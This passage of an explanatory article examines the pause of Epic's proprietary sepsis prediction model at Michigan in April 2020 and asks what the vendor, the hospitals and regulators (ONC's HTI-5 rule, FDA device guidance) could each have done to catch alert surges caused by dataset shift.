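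MetroHealth followed a similar order when it first introduced the model. Slides from its team, published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2021), list internal validation as the first step, with the score running in the background, and the randomized trial came afterward. A hospital ending a pause could do the same by turning alerts on in a random half of its wards and keeping them masked in the rest for a few weeks. Staff would get some alerts back immediately, and the hospital could compare treatment times between the two sets of wards under the same conditions.

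## What a proprietary model hides and who must act

The ESM is proprietary, meaning that Epic owns the model and does not publish its code, and some accounts say this made the episode worse. Epic's ownership limited Michigan, which could not retrain the model. Criticism of Epic's secrecy is fair only if something the company withheld would have led the hospital to act sooner or differently.

### What Michigan could see

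Michigan had the scores, the alerts and the full records of its own patients. According to Epic, it could also see the model's formula and inputs. After the pre-pandemic validation appeared in June 2021, the company said both were available to system administrators who wanted to test the model's reliability, Fierce Healthcare reported. If "formula" includes the weights, staff at customer hospitals could look them up, while outside researchers had to imitate the model.

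Even without Epic's help, a customer could in principle have worked out many of the weights, because each input to a logistic regression adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. In the invented three-input model, a patient with fever and fast breathing scores 4.7, and one who also has an antibiotic order scores 11.9. The difference in log-odds is

ln(0.119 / 0.881) − ln(0.047 / 0.953) = 1.0

which is the model's weight for an antibiotic order. The ESM has more than 40 inputs, and an analyst would need to know how Epic codes each one. But a hospital with 425 patients produces more than 30,000 scores a day to compare.

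| Information | Available to Michigan in April 2020? | Likely effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and inputs | Yes, according to Epic | Could have shown which inputs drove the rise, but not whether the alerts were correct |
| Training data | No | Little, because a model released in 2018 could not have learned from COVID-19 patients |
| Independent accuracy tests | Few or none | Could have discouraged use of the model before the pandemic |
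| Other hospitals' alert rates | No | Could have brought the pause forward and warned hospitals with later outbreaks |

Hospitals can learn something about a model's training data without seeing it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* notes that a publication or a model information sheet typically describes the population a model was trained on. Michigan could have learned from such a sheet how its usual patients differed from those in Epic's training data, but not how COVID-19 patients would differ from both.

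The lack of independent tests probably mattered more than the model's secrecy. The Michigan researchers wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet published one, while Epic said they had overlooked two studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. A hospital could run its own test with only the model's scores and patient outcomes, and Michigan's researchers did so with data that ended six months before the pause. Hospitals without a research group depended on other people's results. If Michigan had known in 2018 that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, it might have set a higher threshold or never turned the alerts on. In April 2020, the same figure would have given the committee one more reason for the pause it chose anyway.

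### An open model would also have alerted more

Alerts rose because more of the hospital's patients had the signs that the ESM uses, so publishing its code would not have prevented the rise. An open model with similar inputs would also have produced more alerts, as would a simple rule based on vital signs. For example, the inflammatory response criteria are public, and a COVID-19 patient with fever and fast breathing meets them.

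Such a rule could easily have flagged more COVID-19 patients than the ESM did. Of 100 patients with both signs, the public rule would flag all of them, while the invented three-input model would flag only those who also had an antibiotic order, which is 67 patients at the March 2020 prescribing rate in Michigan hospitals and 47 at the April rate. The real ESM has many more inputs, so its numbers would differ.

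With a public rule, staff can see why an alert fired. A nurse who knows that an alert means "fever and fast breathing" can tell at once that COVID-19 may explain it, but can't tell this from a score of 8 calculated from 40 inputs unless the software also displays the inputs that contributed most. If the model's weights had been public, a hospital's data scientists could also have reduced the weight for fever, though in early April 2020 they would have had to guess the new value.

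### What only the vendor was placed to notice

The more serious criticism of Epic is that it could have compared alerts across the hundreds of hospitals using its model and warned those that the surge had not yet reached. Each hospital could chart only its own alerts.

If ten hospitals of 425 patients each were in the third week after their first case and followed the pattern of the 24-hospital count, their combined alert share would be about 15.2%, compared with the usual 9.0%. Chance alone would move their combined daily share by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the rise would be unmistakable. A hospital whose first case came two weeks later would be finishing its first week when those ten finished their third, so it would have about two weeks' notice before its own alert count jumped.

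But Epic would have had to compare the right hospitals. If the ten were among 100 customers of the same size and the other 90 still had the usual alert share, the overall share would be 9.6%, the same as the 24 hospitals had in an ordinary week before their first case. The increase would stand out only if someone grouped hospitals by the date their outbreak began.

This argument assumes that Epic could see its customers' alert counts or would have asked for them. Researchers could also combine the data, as Wong and Singh's team did for four health systems, but they published the results 19 months after the pause. A vendor could have set up the comparison in advance instead of having to assemble it afterward, as the researchers did.

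Neither the letter on dataset shift nor Fierce Healthcare's article mentions a warning from Epic to its customers in spring 2020. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since Epic could have warned customers privately and neither text was about Epic's conduct. Michigan would have gained less from a warning than most hospitals, because few others were far ahead of it in the outbreak and its nurses raised the problem themselves.

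Making the model open would not have provided a warning either. If hundreds of hospitals download a free model, nobody may know who is using it. Epic at least had a list of customers, so a proprietary model could have helped in this respect.

### Epic's response to the 2021 study

Epic defended the model's accuracy after the June 2021 validation. It told Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and data, and had defined sepsis differently from Epic. The company said more than 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics had "access and transparency into Epic's models and supporting documentation." In a statement to Tech Brew's *Study*, it said the researchers' scenario was hypothetical and lacked the validation, analysis and tuning that organizations need to do before deploying a model.

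Some of this is fair, because the definitions did differ and hospitals should test a model on their own patients before relying on it. Wong and colleagues gave hospitals the same advice about version 2 in 2026.

The point about tuning is much weaker, because customers could tune only the threshold in the original model. The scenario was not hypothetical either, since the researchers used Michigan's own threshold. Epic's figure of 2,300 hospitals refers to access to its models in general, while 170 hospitals and care providers had implemented the sepsis tool, according to Pew. Access to documentation also does not replace independent evidence of accuracy.

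These replies concern the model's performance in ordinary times. They show Epic's division of the work, in which the company developed and improved the model with health systems, and each hospital validated and tuned it. That division leaves open who should notice when a validated model is used on patients with a new disease.

### Vendor, hospital and regulator

Finlayson and colleagues assign most of the responsibility for handling dataset shift to hospitals. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* lists 14 questions, each with instructions for clinicians, the governance committee or both, and none assigns a separate duty to the vendor. The letter also notes that vendors commonly provide updated measures of local performance, and it recommends that hospitals work with developers on continuous monitoring.

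Hospitals should make the decisions that depend on their staff and patients. Only Michigan knew how many alerts its nurses could answer, and its governing committee could stop the alerts within hours. But hospitals can't be responsible for facts they have no way to know.

Vendors should tell hospitals when a model's scores are unreliable. Epic's internal tests of version 2 found that scores varied too much in a patient's first hour at the hospital if no complete blood count was available, and the company recommended disregarding them. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had a usable score. A hospital that did not know about this limitation could wrongly assume that the model gave usable scores from the moment patients arrived.

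A regulator can require vendors and hospitals to do these jobs, and can collect reports that neither would publish. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that in 2021 no formal system existed for monitoring the ESM across sites, and nobody was required to report centrally when faulty AI led to inadequate care. With central reporting, a regulator might have received similar complaints from several hospitals in April 2020 and connected them without access to Epic's data.

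### Federal disclosure rules

Federal rules began to require disclosure about predictive tools in January 2025, nearly five years after the pause. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for health-record software. It required developers of certified software to provide 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These attributes included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and test results, and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

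Those requirements still apply in early December 2026 but are about to end. ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, on October 26, and most of it takes effect on December 28, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The proposed version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34. ONC kept many of the criteria it had proposed to remove, but it dropped the AI disclosures, often called model cards.

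ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that removing burdensome requirements gives developers more time for what health care providers need. As Nonalgorithmic summarizes them, ONC's reasons for dropping the model cards were that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The Michigan episode supports both observations about who reads the cards, since a nurse with too many alerts would not have stopped to read one, but the governing committee could have used one.

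Even if the old requirements had been in force in April 2020, they would probably not have produced a warning then. Epic would have had to disclose how it had trained and tested the model, which could have influenced Michigan's choice of threshold years earlier, but the disclosure would not have included current alert counts.

The risk-management requirement comes closer. Pennic (2026) writes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that HTI-5 ends certification audits of how developers monitor "model drift" and reduce risks, along with developers' duty to keep the disclosures up to date. A developer might have caught the surge by monitoring drift every week but would have missed it with yearly reviews. Monitoring also helps a hospital only if the developer reports what it finds.

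### The FDA's position on sepsis alerts

The FDA's current guidance treats a sepsis alert as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains them, the software must

- not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of signals
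- display or analyze medical information
- support a clinician's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive
- let the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently.

The presentation's examples of devices include software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Such software fails the third criterion because its output is specific, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The FDA is concerned that people under time pressure tend to rely on the software instead of checking its reasoning.

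Another of the FDA's examples suggests that the ESM would be regulated even if Epic argued that it predicts sepsis rather than detects it. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Singh described the ESM's score as a six-hour risk, which falls within that window.

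The FDA recommends that software, proprietary or not, meet the fourth criterion by including a plain-language account of its development, data and validation. An open sepsis model that provided all of this would still count as a device, because the decision it supports is urgent.

FDA regulation was less settled when Michigan paused its alerts. The law was in force, but the FDA had issued only draft guidance, in 2017 and 2019. It published the first final version in September 2022 and the current one in January 2026. Pew reported that the ESM did not have to undergo FDA review before hospitals used it.

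Classifying the model as a medical device would not necessarily have led to a warning either. A review before release would have relied on data from patients treated before COVID-19. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but a rise in alerts from software that calculates as designed doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

Under HTI-5, a sepsis alert's safety therefore depends mainly on how the FDA applies its guidance. Nonalgorithmic argues that once the rule takes effect, developers will have no federal obligation to monitor how their predictive tools perform after release. That may be true for the many tools that are not devices, but it would not hold for sepsis alerts if the FDA enforces its own interpretation.

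A regulator that finds a problem does not always tell the people affected. In its pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, the process of deciding in advance whether to pay for a treatment, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare did not announce this and that the records became public only through a lawsuit. Monitoring would have helped other ESM customers in April 2020 only if it had come with a duty to notify them.

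### Two versions in use

In August 2025, three years after version 2 appeared, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original model that Michigan had paused, according to figures from Epic in Wong and colleagues. Slightly fewer organizations used version 2 by the same figures, 95 in all, with 731 hospitals. Wong and colleagues do not report how many hospitals the organizations using the original run.

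If another new disease filled their wards, organizations using the original version would have the same few options as Michigan did, and a less accurate model than version 2. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions at four health systems, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than version 2's at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to act, version 2 kept most of its accuracy, but the original did not.

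Local tuning would not have prevented the surge in alerts, because a hospital tunes version 2 on its past patients. A version tuned in 2019 would, like the original, have been built without data from COVID-19 patients. Tuning also makes each hospital's model slightly different, so a vendor's test results from other hospitals are a less reliable guide to its performance. A vendor could still watch for a surge by comparing each hospital's alerts with that hospital's own baseline.

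Epic tested version 2 at three sites and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues got these figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025, almost three years after the version's release. The figures agree well with the researchers' own results, but a hospital choosing a model should be able to find them without a meeting.

The federal disclosure requirements are about to end, so Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every model update. For a surge like the one in 2020, a more useful clause would require the vendor to compare alert rates across its customers and notify them within days of a large change.
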